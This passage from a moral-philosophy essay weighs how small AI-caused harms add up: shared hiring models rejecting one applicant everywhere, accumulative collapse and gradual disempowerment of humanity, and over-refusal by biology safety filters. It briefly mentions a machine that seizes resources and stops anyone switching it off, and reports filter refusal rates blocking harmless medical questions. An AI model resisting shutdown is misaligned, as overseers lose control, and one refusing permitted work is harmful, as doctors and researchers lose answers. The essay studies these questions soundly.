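Taurek objected that no one in a crowd suffers the crowd's total pain, but one applicant does suffer all 20 of her rejections. John Rawls relies on the same contrast in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) when he complains that utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons. One person can reasonably accept a painful hour at the dentist to avoid a worse month later, but Rawls objects to treating a whole society as if it were that one person.

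Scanlon's theory supports the same conclusion, because an individual may object to all the burdens a principle would impose on her. An applicant can therefore object to a hiring system that leaves her without work, even though she could hardly object to any one employer's decision.

Suppose a labour inspectorate can either repair the shared model or remove a hazard that will kill one warehouse worker. If it counts each decision separately, the model causes two million minor harms. A full aggregator would repair the model, because those harms total 2,000,000 and the death counts for 1,000,000. A limited aggregator would remove the hazard, because minor claims don't count against a death, and an opponent of aggregation would too. If the inspectorate counts people instead, the model seriously harms 100,000 of them. The limited aggregator would now repair the model, because serious claims do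 count against a death and these total 1,000,000,000. The other two would choose as before.

Counting harms by system is the same mistake as counting them by decision. Each employer's software causes a given person at most one minor harm, and incident scales that grade one event at a time would give all 20 systems their lowest rating.

### When losses interact

Being shut out of work is much worse than the sum of the rejections that cause it. If each rejection is a minor harm with a strength of 1, twenty add up to 20, which is less than one moderate harm. Even 500 add up to only 500, far below the 10,000 for being shut out of work. The harm of each rejection depends on the others, because one acceptance would have been enough. Nineteen rejections hardly matter to someone who gets the twentieth job.

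Rejections can also make later rejections more likely. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege the software relies on signs such as gaps in employment, which can put disabled people at a disadvantage. If that is true, each month without work weakens the next application while the applicant's savings run out.

Full aggregators need to notice this too. One who adds up rejections gets two million in both columns of the table, so she has no reason to care whether employers share a model. One who adds up losses of well-being, as utilitarians do, gets about 2,000,000 for independent errors and 1,000,000,000 for the shared model, so she thinks sharing is about 500 times as bad.

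Several losses within one life are sometimes less bad together than the sum of how bad each is alone. Temkin imagines a very long life and asks whether one extra mosquito bite a month could ever be worse than two years of torture. Most people would take the bites, however long the life. So some of the resistance to adding up small harms doesn't come from the separateness of persons. An opponent of aggregation can accept this fairly easily by saying that the strength of a claim depends on how much worse the person's life goes, and that no formula for adding up the parts of a life will always give the answer.

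### Who must answer for the total?

Each employer can truthfully say that it rejected the applicant only once. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a case of this kind. A thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims, and together they cause agony. Parfit thinks each torturer acts wrongly because of what they do together, even if no single press makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

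Employers have less of an excuse than the torturers in one respect. Given the other 19 rejections, each employer could have prevented the applicant's whole loss by accepting her. But if we attribute that whole loss to each of the 20 employers, we count a harm of 10,000 as 200,000. It makes more sense to count the loss once, then ask who could have prevented it and what they would have had to give up to do so.

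The vendor is the obvious candidate to fix the error, since one repair would remove it everywhere. Workday replies that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process" (ITPro, *‘The claims in the suit are false’*). Lin's 2024 order describes what can go wrong if vendors are never held responsible for their tools. She asked Workday's lawyer to imagine a vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers would not know, so they would not be guilty of intentional discrimination, and unless the vendor counts as their agent, it seems that nobody would be. Vendors may also be unable to see the pattern of rejections. The 2025 order notes that Workday's contracts bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data except under a court order.

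A company that knows its competitors use the same software can still expect that many of the people it rejects are being rejected elsewhere too. It could have someone read a sample of the rejected applications. If rival vendors' software makes similar errors, as the work on language models suggests, no single firm can correct them all, and a regulator would have to track applicants across the market.

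The law may also leave out some of the people with the strongest claims. The plaintiffs suing Workday have to show that its software disadvantages a group the law protects. An applicant whom every model rejects because of an unusual career or an odd résumé layout may not belong to such a group, but she loses just as much.

### How much of a life should count?

One person's losses can also come from different sources. Imagine a woman who is wrongly told she owes a welfare debt, loses an account to a wrongful ban and then fails 20 automated job screenings. It seems odd to treat these losses as unrelated when she suffers all three, but it also seems unfair to blame a hiring firm for the debt. On Voorhoeve's account, the strength of a claim depends partly on how badly off its holder would be. The debt and the ban therefore strengthen her claim to a fair screening by making her worse off, even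 though the hiring firm did not cause them.

The account doesn't settle whether "badly off" refers to a person's whole life or to their situation now. A whole-life measure weakens the case of people suing over age. Nearly everyone who starts out young grows old, so a tool that favours the young might burden everyone in turn. A rejected man of 55 has also had decades of work, so on this measure his claim is weaker than that of a 25-year-old who has never had a job. Dennis McKerlie objects to whole-life equality by imagining a society in which two classes swap places halfway through life. Everyone's life contains the same total, but many people still find the inequality at each moment objectionable. A measure of the 55-year-old's situation now would take into account that he can't pay this month's rent with wages he spent at 30.

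Adding small harms over a whole life also weakens the relevance threshold. Suppose an automated check takes half an hour from someone every day for 50 years, and each delay has a strength of 1. Her claim has a strength of 18,250, which is enough to count against a death, and 55 people like her outweigh one death. That isn't absurd, since each of them loses about 380 full days. But a limited aggregator who adds harms within lives will agree with full aggregators more often when small harms keep falling on the same people. If each harm falls on a different person, he still ignores them all. To keep the threshold from weakening, he could add up only the harms that one policy or system causes, but then the 20 rejections would become separate again whenever the employers used different vendors.

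A middle course seems best for hiring, which is to consider a person's rejections over one job search, from when she starts applying until she finds a job. Rejections from four years ago, in a search that ended with a job, have little to do with whether she is shut out of work today.

### Varied models and random selection

The obvious remedy is for employers to use different models. In the invented example, if the 20 employers split equally between two models with independent errors, every employer rejects 10,000 people, compared with 100,000 under one model. The number falls to 1,000 with three models and 100 with four. But if a person rejected by one model has a 50% chance of being rejected by each of the others, 12,500 people are still rejected by every employer with four models.

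Different models may also be less accurate. Suppose employers replace the shared model with 20 independent ones that wrongly reject 15% of qualified applicants. Wrongful rejections rise from two million to three million, but almost no qualified applicant is rejected everywhere. An inspector who counts decisions would consider this worse. But employers might not lose by it. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in "Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" (2021) that firms sharing one algorithm can end up with worse hires overall, even if that algorithm is more accurate than the alternative for any single firm.

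Creel and Hellman recommend adding randomness. Employers could keep the shared model but have a person read a random one in ten of the applications it rejects. If the reader recognises every qualified applicant, about 88,000 of the 100,000 get past at least one screening, and the other 12,000 are still rejected everywhere. The drawback is the extra reading, most of which would be spent on applications the model had rightly rejected.

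Shomik Jain, Creel and Ashia Wilson go further in "Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized" (2024). They argue that when there are not enough jobs or places for everyone with a claim, a lottery that gives people with stronger claims better odds can respect all the claims better than a fixed ranking. Taurek's coin toss rests on a similar idea. The top-ranked applicant can object that she lost a job to chance. Her complaint is reasonable if the ranking was accurate, but much weaker if she came first by a margin smaller than the ranking's usual error.

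Neither remedy creates jobs, so if 100,000 people would otherwise spend a year out of work, hiring them sooner makes other applicants wait longer. Spread evenly over all one million applicants, the same lost time comes to about five weeks each. An opponent of aggregation prefers to spread it, because someone facing a year without work has a stronger claim than someone facing five weeks. If five weeks is bad enough to count against a year, full and limited aggregators both prefer to spread the lost time only if the year is more than ten times as bad. That is likely for people who could live on savings for five weeks but would lose their homes within a year, and less likely for people with no savings.

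## Accumulated damage to shared institutions

In hiring, small losses accumulate for one person, who then has a strong claim. AI may also damage things that many people share, such as courts, elections and the ideas in circulation. Some researchers think that many such modest harms could add up to a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. If they are right, dismissing the modest harms one by one could be a terrible mistake. But people who each lose a little don't seem to have claims that count against a death, and it is unclear whether a society can have a claim of its own.

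### How small disruptions could end in collapse

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause such a catastrophe. On the *decisive* hypothesis, it is a single abrupt event. The standard example is a superintelligent machine that wants only to make paperclips, so it seizes the world's resources and stops anyone from switching it off. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions weakens society until a trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

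She illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In this scenario, deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have turned household devices into networks that attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to make pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. People censor themselves because they assume that someone is watching.

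Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Governments can't coordinate a response because years of disinformation have destroyed trust, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Each problem makes the next harder to contain.

Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how fast COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic does show how quickly trouble can spread, but most of those economies also recovered. The second objection is that nobody can track so many interacting harms. She thinks their complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. That is fair, but her reply doesn't include an estimate of how likely a collapse is.

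She also doesn't discuss how severe the scenario's triggering event is. She says that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, but a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids would be a deadly disaster even in a healthy one. The scenario therefore doesn't show that small harms would be enough.

### Losing control without a disaster

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a process that needs no trigger. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

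1. Economies, cultures and states serve people's interests fairly well at present.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need people. About 60% of US national income pays for labour, and governments depend on taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
3. AI that does this work more cheaply will make people less necessary. Firms and states that refuse to use it will lose to those that don't.
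4. Governments and markets will then have less reason to give people what they want. Oil-rich states that don't depend on taxes already tend to pay less attention to their citizens.
5. Each system's drift will speed up the others', as when companies spend their profits on changing laws and public opinion.
6. People may end up permanently unable to influence what happens to them.

This can happen without any AI system seeking power. The obvious remedies can also make things worse. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people rely on the state for money while the state no longer needs them.

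Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people are rich but have little say. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) also allows that people could stay numerous and prosperous while permanently losing their influence. Its definition of permanent disempowerment also requires that they lose every realistic means of regaining it.

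Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that both scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that makes them better, and that the people in them mostly watch their own decline. In reality, English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. He also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, the European Union and China, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely.

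The objection is good, though slightly overstated. Kasirzadeh does mention citizens who resist surveillance, but in her account governments respond with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could help states predict and shut down unrest, and that automated forces wouldn't refuse orders as human soldiers sometimes do. Jedlička's alternative isn't reassuring either, since he expects that fear of advanced AI may cause serious social conflict before the technology itself does.

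Other critics doubt that owners and politicians would let themselves lose power. If AI systems do what their owners want, the owners can ask them where things are heading and change course. These critics think it more likely that a few people will end up with nearly all the power. A common reply is that competition puts cautious owners at a disadvantage. A firm that waits days for its directors to approve each decision may lose customers to a rival whose AI decides in seconds. This reply is strong for firms in fast-moving markets but weaker for a government with no rival on its own territory. However, it may not matter much to an ordinary citizen who has lost her influence whether AI systems or billionaires now have it.

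### Better stories that are more alike

These are scenarios, but one kind of shared loss can already be measured. In "Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content" (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to write a story of about eight sentences. A random third had no help. Of the rest, some could ask OpenAI's GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, for one story idea, and others could ask it for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing at first which writers had used AI.

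Readers rated stories by writers who could request five ideas from AI about 8% higher for novelty than unassisted stories, and about 9% higher for usefulness, which included how suitable and publishable a story seemed. The least creative writers gained most, while the most creative gained little or nothing. But the AI-assisted stories were also roughly a tenth more similar to one another than the unassisted ones, as measured by text-comparison software.

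The experiment used one small task and a single model, and a similarity score is a crude measure of variety. Professional novelists who use several models might not converge at all. It is also hard to say who in the experiment has a complaint, since on the whole the writers got better ratings and their readers got better stories, though someone who read all 293 might have found them a little more boring.

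### Smuha's three kinds of harm

*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of harm. *Individual harm* is a wrongful setback to one person's interests, as when a biased face recognition system leads to discrimination against someone. *Collective harm* is the sum of such harms to the members of a group, for example all the people of colour whom the system scans. *Societal harm* damages an interest that society as a whole holds, "over and above the sum of individual interests". Everyone, including people the system never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its members equally.

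Her other examples are elections and the rule of law. A company that uses personal data to manipulate voters also affects people who never shared any data. If officials approve an AI system's decisions without understanding them, everyone loses some assurance that the government is acting lawfully.

The legal scholar Smuha worries that the law mostly relies on injured individuals to sue. They may not know what happened to them, or they may have agreed to it in return for a free service. Often the harm is too small to be worth a lawsuit, which she calls the "threshold problem". *Collective societal risks a blind spot in AI governance*, an analysis by Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, likewise argues that risks which build up through repetition and scale fall between the categories of EU law. Limited aggregation has a similar problem, because losses too small to justify a lawsuit are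 also too small to count against a death.

Smuha's definition leaves open who holds the societal interest. Her account of equality suggests that each of us has an interest in living in a fair society. In that case the claims belong to individuals, and the familiar tests apply. But she also says that the societal interest is more than the sum of individual interests, which suggests that society itself can be harmed.

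### The harmless torturers

Derek Parfit's *harmless torturers*, mentioned in connection with employers who each reject an applicant once, each press a button that makes no victim's pain noticeably worse, but together the presses cause agony. Parfit contrasts this with the "bad old days", when the victims suffered just as much but each torturer gave one victim severe pain by turning a switch a thousand times.

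There are two ways to explain why the harmless torturers still act wrongly. One is to add up what each of them does: each inflicts a thousandth of the agony on a thousand people, which equals the whole agony of one person. The other is to look at what they do together.

A limited aggregator needs the second explanation. Suppose the final pain is a serious harm with a strength of 10,000, so each press adds 10 to each victim's loss. Suppose also that a torturer who refuses will lose his job, a loss with a strength of 2,000. If we ignore the special wrong of hurting someone yourself and judge one press alone, a thousand victims each have a claim of 10 against the torturer's claim of 2,000. Each victim's claim is less than a hundredth as strong as his, so none counts and he may press. All thousand torturers can reason the same way. But if we judge the presses together, each victim has a claim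 of 10,000, and the torturers must stop.

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, people die in blackouts and wars, and the survivors may never rebuild. The dead have grave claims, however many small disruptions led to their deaths. The early disruptions matter as causes of those deaths, so the case for preventing them doesn't depend on adding up people's irritation with deepfakes. A limited aggregator can therefore accept the accumulative hypothesis without changing their threshold, provided they judge the disruptions together. The same goes for absolute disempowerment, in which people can't afford food. These catastrophes may never happen, which raises the question of how to weigh claims under risk. The same question arises for sudden mass death from AI-assisted weapons.

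### Losses that are grave for no one

Relative disempowerment is different because nobody starves. Suppose a country has 50 million adults and each loses a little influence over how it is governed. If each loss is minor, a full aggregator adds them up to 50,000,000, as much as fifty deaths. Neither a limited aggregator nor an opponent of aggregation gives them any weight against even one death.

One reply is that the loss isn't minor. A single vote hardly ever decides an election, but living under a government that can ignore you is worse than losing one vote. When applying Voorhoeve's sympathy test, few people would say you may let a stranger die to keep your vote in one election, but many would say you may do so to avoid a lifetime without political rights. If that lifetime is a serious loss, 101 people who face it can outweigh a death, and no special theory of societal harm is needed.

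This reply covers dictatorship better than prosperous drift. It is also unclear what people lose if their wishes change along with their circumstances. *Memetic Capture* (2026) calls this the "reflexivity problem". Culture shapes the preferences people use to judge it, so they may never feel a cultural change driven by AI as a loss. If well-being consists only in getting what one wants, they have lost none and so have no claim. They do have claims if well-being also includes thinking for oneself, though nobody will press those claims.

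When the individual losses really are small, there are three main ways to object to them without accepting full aggregation. We can test whether each one still relies on unlimited adding by doubling the number of people who lose a little, changing nothing else, and seeing whether the objection becomes twice as strong.

### A claim held by a group

Perhaps the people of a country have a claim that no citizen has alone. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argues that a group has a right to a shared good, such as self-government, when its members' interests in that good together justify imposing a duty on others, although no single member's interest would be enough.

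Raz was explaining what group rights are. Using his account to weigh them against deaths would allow unlimited adding. If small interests together justify a duty, twice as many justify a stronger one, and the account sets no minimum for how much each member must stand to lose. The football fans in Scanlon's example share an interest in an uninterrupted match, so with enough fans the account would justify leaving Jones trapped under the equipment.

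Alternatively, the group could have a claim whose strength doesn't depend on its size. Iceland's claim to govern itself would then be as strong as India's, which fits the equal votes of states in the United Nations General Assembly. This passes the check, but somebody has to choose the strength. If the group's claim is only as strong as one grave claim, two deaths outweigh the end of a country's democracy, which is hard to believe when so many people have risked their lives for democracy. If it is as strong as a million people's claims not to die, a government could let thousands of people die to protect an election. The severity scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts puts worldwide democratic collapse on the same level as more than a million deaths, though they doubt that the levels match.

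Group claims are easiest to accept where a group already exists and can speak for itself. Kulveit and colleagues compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions may be flourishing while they have little influence over the states they live in. These peoples have institutions that make demands on their behalf, but humanity as a whole does not. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no defined authority or explicit objectives, and that it can lose control through many separate decisions to delegate, each of them often sensible. If humanity held a claim, someone would have to decide what humanity wants, and that person would have a great deal of power.

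### Value that is owed to no one

In *What We Owe to Each Other*, Scanlon allows that some things matter for reasons that don't come from any individual's standpoint. We have reason not to destroy the Grand Canyon, for instance, even if nobody would be worse off. He calls such reasons *impersonal* and doesn't let them count as grounds for rejecting a principle. He places them in a wider part of morality than what people owe each other.

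Self-government and a varied literature could have this kind of value. That would explain why the loss of variety in Doshi and Hauser's experiment might be regrettable even though the writers did better on average. It would also give a regulator a reason to keep several AI models in use or to protect local newspapers without identifying a victim.

Impersonal reasons count for much less when a life is at stake. Scanlon thinks that what we owe to individuals usually takes priority over other values, so his view would rarely permit letting someone die to preserve variety in fiction. He does allow impersonal values to matter indirectly, because a person can object to a principle that would prevent her from living in a way that respects those values. But her objection is a personal claim, and probably a modest one for most people.

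Whether unlimited aggregation returns depends on what the impersonal value is. The value of a democracy doesn't obviously double when its population does. The total amount of influence people have does double, but if that total counts as an impersonal good, the total pain of many headaches can just as easily count as an impersonal evil, and enough headaches could again outweigh a grave harm. Johann Frick's account of risk ran into the same difficulty when he appealed to general reasons to make people better off. Anyone who combines impersonal reasons with limited aggregation therefore has to say which goods qualify and explain why comfort doesn't.

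### The people harmed later

The remaining option is to look for people whom the damage will eventually hurt badly. Suppose a government plans to close an independent appeals tribunal and let an AI system review complaints. The money needed to keep the tribunal could instead remove a hazard that will kill one person. The closure immediately takes a little legal protection from each of 50 million citizens. A few years later, a faulty debt programme that the tribunal would have stopped causes 200 people to lose their homes. Their claims are serious and add up to 2,000,000, so a limited aggregator who can foresee this keeps the tribunal. If the programme would only send out 20,000 false bills, each a moderate harm, he removes the hazard.

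This option doesn't require any new kind of claim, and each claim that counts passes the relevance test on its own. It also fits how most people defend institutions, since we want independent courts, for example, mainly because of what happens to people without them.

This argument can be stretched too far. Almost any nuisance that affects enough people will contribute to somebody's death, as when a slow website delays a prescription. If we follow every such causal chain, a limited aggregator will often reach the same verdicts as a full one. The deaths are real, so this is still limited aggregation, but the evidence for the chain has to be good, and with institutions it is usually poor. Robodebt continued for years after tribunal members began rejecting its calculations.

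The table compares these answers in the tribunal case, on the assumption that each citizen's immediate loss is minor.

| What grounds the objection to closing the tribunal | Weight against one death | If twice as many citizens lose a little |
|---|---|---|
| Each citizen's own claim, under limited aggregation | None | No change |
| A group claim based on adding members' interests | As much as 50 deaths | Doubles |
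| A group claim of fixed strength, equal to one death | A tie | No change |
| An impersonal value | Unspecified, but probably little on Scanlon's view | No change, unless the value is a total |
| The 200 people who will lose their homes | As much as two deaths | No change |

Gradual change creates a further problem for claims by later victims. Which people are born depends on when their parents meet and conceive, and a transformation of work and politics over several generations would change that timing for nearly everyone. Someone born in 2120 into a society governed by machines would probably never have existed otherwise. Unless her life isn't worth living, she can't say that the change made her worse off. Parfit called this the *non-identity problem*. On Voorhoeve's account, a claim's strength depends partly on how much its holder would gain from help, so hers may have no strength, even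 if her life is much worse than the lives other people would have had without the change. The option therefore works best for harms to people who are already alive.

If machines governed well and nobody ever suffered badly, there would be no later victims. A limited aggregator who doesn't consider losing influence a serious loss in itself could then object to relative disempowerment only by accepting a group claim of fixed strength or an impersonal value. Full aggregation doesn't necessarily give a stronger objection. If people came to like the arrangement, and well-being means getting what one wants, a full aggregator would have no losses to add up.

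## Filters against AI-assisted weapons: false refusals and a small chance of mass death

Someone could use an AI system to help start an epidemic on purpose and kill a great many people, though this will probably never happen. Developers try to make it less likely with filters, usually smaller AI models that check users' requests and the main model's answers and block those that touch on biological or chemical weapons. The filters also block harmless questions. Most of these false refusals waste a minute of someone's time or leave them with a slightly worse answer, so each is a minor harm, with a strength of 1 on the four-step ladder.

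### How often filters block harmless questions

*Constitutional Classifiers* (early 2025) describes a test of filters on 5,000 conversations sampled at random from Claude.ai, the chatbot service of the AI company Anthropic. The filters raised the refusal rate by only 0.38%. But many conversations have nothing to do with biology, so this average doesn't show how the filters affect people who ask about it.

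Anthropic accepted far more false refusals when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with "almost all biology queries blocked" because misuse could be catastrophic. When the filter blocks a query, the system is supposed to pass it to a weaker Claude model. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everybody, including people with no interest in biology.

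*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) measured the filter's effect before Anthropic narrowed it. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues gave Fable 5, two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 questions from eight medical and biological tests. On the text tests, the other three models refused at most 0.4% of the questions. The table shows Fable 5's refusals on six of the tests.

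| Test | Questions | Refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist exam questions with images | 400 | 8.0% |
| Specialist exam questions, text only | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| Questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| Questions about research abstracts | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| Microscope images of tissue | 171 | 41.5% |
| Diagnosis of rare diseases | 1,122 | 99.4% |

Fable 5 missed 258 of the licensing questions, and the other three models all answered 215 of those correctly, so difficulty doesn't explain most of the refusals. The refusals could also be erratic. Fable 5 answered two of the three rare-disease cases with a diagnosis of Marfan syndrome and refused the third. Okonkwo and colleagues, who used the interface for programmers, found no sign of the switch to a weaker model. All 1,945 refusals came back labelled as Fable 5's own, usually with no text.

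Other testers had similar trouble. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions. Artificial Analysis used a broader mix of tasks and saw the system switch to the weaker model on roughly 8% of them.

In August Anthropic retrained the filter, and in its own tests switches over biology fell by about 85%. People should now get answers to most everyday questions about symptoms or laboratory results. Anthropic did not publish the new rate, so it is hard to say how many harmless questions the filter still blocks. Its help page for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, still advises against using either for professional biology research.

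False refusals also vary widely between models. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test in which models had to screen biological sequences, half of them harmless. Of the 100 harmless sequences, Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18 and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Published rates rose steeply between early 2025 and June 2026 and fell in August, though each test counted something different.

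### How much help could an attacker get?

Anthropic justifies the filter by what the model can do. It reports that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". In September it released the successor in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), they are the same model, but Fable 5.1, the public version, has extra safeguards in "high-risk, dual-use domains", fields such as biology where the same knowledge can help or harm. Only approved users can get Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. These are Anthropic's judgements of its own product, and outsiders can't easily check them.

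The largest public experiment on whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory found less cause for alarm. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models, running without safety filters, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core tasks.

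AI may have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

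The trial is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker might lack. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, since newer models may help more and people are getting better at using them. Anthropic's warning concerns a 2026 model used by sophisticated attackers, so the trial doesn't contradict it.

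### When refusals count against a risk of death

On the ex ante view, which multiplies each loss by its probability, a person's claim to the filter depends on how much it reduces her chance of dying. If a refusal has a strength of 1 and the filter removes a one-in-100 chance of death, her claim has a strength of 10,000. A limited aggregator treats the refusal as irrelevant because it is only one ten-thousandth as strong, so no number of refusals can justify removing the filter. If the filter removes a one-in-10,000 chance, her claim has a strength of 100, and a refusal counts because it is exactly one hundredth as strong. With a million people at risk, the claims add up to 100 million, and 200 million refusals outweigh them.

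A full aggregator would remove the filter in that case too, but she doesn't care how the risk is spread. If the filter removed a one-in-100 chance of death for only 10,000 people, their claims would also add up to 100,000,000 and she would give the same answer. The limited aggregator would keep the filter for the 10,000 people and remove it for the million, although it prevents 100 deaths on average in both cases. A tiny difference in risk can also change his verdict. If the filter removed a one-in-9,900 chance of death for each of the million people, rather than one in 10,000, each claim would be about 101 and no number of refusals would count against it. Nobody can estimate the chance of an attack that precisely.

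Even a trial of this size leaves too much uncertainty to settle whether a limited aggregator should count refusals. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people each have a one-in-10,000 chance of dying in a deliberate epidemic if attackers have no AI, and that unfiltered AI multiplies this chance by the same factor as it multiplied success on a typical task. At the central estimate, the filter lowers each person's chance of dying by 0.42 in 10,000, so each person's claim is 42 and refusals count. At the top of the range, the claim is 162 and refusals don't count. At the bottom, AI hinders attackers and the filter protects nobody. These figures aren't estimates of the real risk, because success on one laboratory task is a poor stand-in for the chance of an attack.

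All this assumes that the people refused and the people at risk are different. An epidemic could reach almost anyone, so the users may be at risk as well. If the filter refuses a user once and removes a one-in-10,000 chance of her death, she loses 1 and gains 100, so she has no claim against it. When everybody is at risk, a single refusal leaves each user better off if the filter cuts her chance of dying by more than one in a million. This is probably the best argument for a broad filter, because people who disagree about aggregation can all accept it. It is weaker for a biologist whom the filter refuses 500 times, because it then has to cut her chance of dying by more than one in 2,000.

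Some refusals can also endanger patients. Many of the rare-disease cases that Fable 5 refused involved severe inherited disorders in young children, for whom a late diagnosis can be fatal. A doctor could use Opus 4.8 instead, unless her hospital allows only Fable 5. Opus 4.8 refused none of the cases and had the right diagnosis among its ten suggestions 56.8% of the time. Filters can also slow drug research. Anthropic itself gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by studying toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic offers verified life scientists a version with looser safeguards, which meets some of these claims. If the filter still delayed a treatment long enough for a hundred patients to die, there would be grave claims both for and against it.

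### A hundred Texans and eight million New Yorkers

Francis, whose compromise between the ex ante and ex post views was covered in the discussion of AI search, describes a case with this structure. A hundred Texans will certainly die unless we save them. There is also a one-in-10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will all be killed. We know everyone's name and can help only one group. Protecting the New Yorkers saves 800 lives on average, but 9,999 times out of 10,000 it saves nobody.

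On the ex ante view, each New Yorker has a claim of 100, which is one ten-thousandth as strong as a Texan's, so a limited aggregator saves the Texans. The New Yorkers' claims are also weak on most versions of the ex post view, which looks at the harms people will actually suffer, because probably nobody in New York will die. On this view, the users of AI search had a strong claim because it was practically certain that about a hundred of them would die.

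Francis would save the New Yorkers. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. As in Ted's case, we should stop a lottery that will kill 800 of the eight million New Yorkers rather than save one named man, so the New Yorkers' claims must count against his.
2. How strong one person's claim is, and whether it counts, can't depend on whether other people have similar claims alongside hers. So a single New Yorker with a one-in-10,000 chance of dying would also have a claim that counts.
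3. For the same reason, it can't matter whether the eight million risks strike separately or all together.
4. The New Yorkers' claims therefore count against the Texans', and they add up to 800,000,000 against 100,000,000.

Someone who wants to save the Texans will probably resist the second step. He can say that the lottery gives the New Yorkers relevant claims only because 800 of them are going to die. Francis answers, as he did about Bill's lottery ticket, that if a New Yorker's claim gets stronger because her neighbours are in the lottery too, we are no longer comparing people one at a time.

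Steuwer disagrees at the first step and seems to think that saving the named man is defensible when the chances are objective, as in a truly random draw. He argues that saving the many unnamed people, together with other plausible judgements, leads to circular preferences. He also argues that it begs the question to describe the choice as letting 800 people die when we could equally say that eight million people run a small risk. Francis replies that limited aggregation leads to circular preferences anyway and that both descriptions are true.

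Steuwer's defence may not extend to weapons. Either somebody is already planning an attack or nobody is, so a figure of one in 10,000 mostly measures our ignorance, unlike the chance of drawing a particular ticket.

### Very small probabilities

Francis's view is that a lower probability of harm reduces a claim's weight but not its ability to stay relevant. This view is easy to mistake for a much stricter one, on which a claim against a one-in-a-billion chance of death could also make smaller claims irrelevant, as a claim against certain death does. The stricter view would forbid almost every convenience. We couldn't drive to a restaurant, and a company would have to keep any filter that reduced the risk at all, however many harmless questions it blocked.

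Francis avoids this because, on his view, a low probability also makes a claim less able to exclude other claims. A claim against a one-in-a-billion chance of death has strength 0.001, so refusals still count against it. One refusal weighs exactly as much as a thousand such claims.

Some philosophers argue that anything we do will eventually lead to somebody's death. On Francis's view, conveniences still count even if this is true, because our choices barely change any particular person's chance of dying.

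The difficulty comes when the competing claims are against certain death, because then no probability is too small to count. Suppose a quadrillion people will live in the future, a figure some philosophers consider reasonable, and we can remove a one-in-a-trillion chance that all of them will be killed. That saves 1,000 lives on average, so Francis, like a full aggregator, has to let the hundred Texans die to remove it, although the precaution will almost certainly make no difference to anyone.

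### Curran's ten patients

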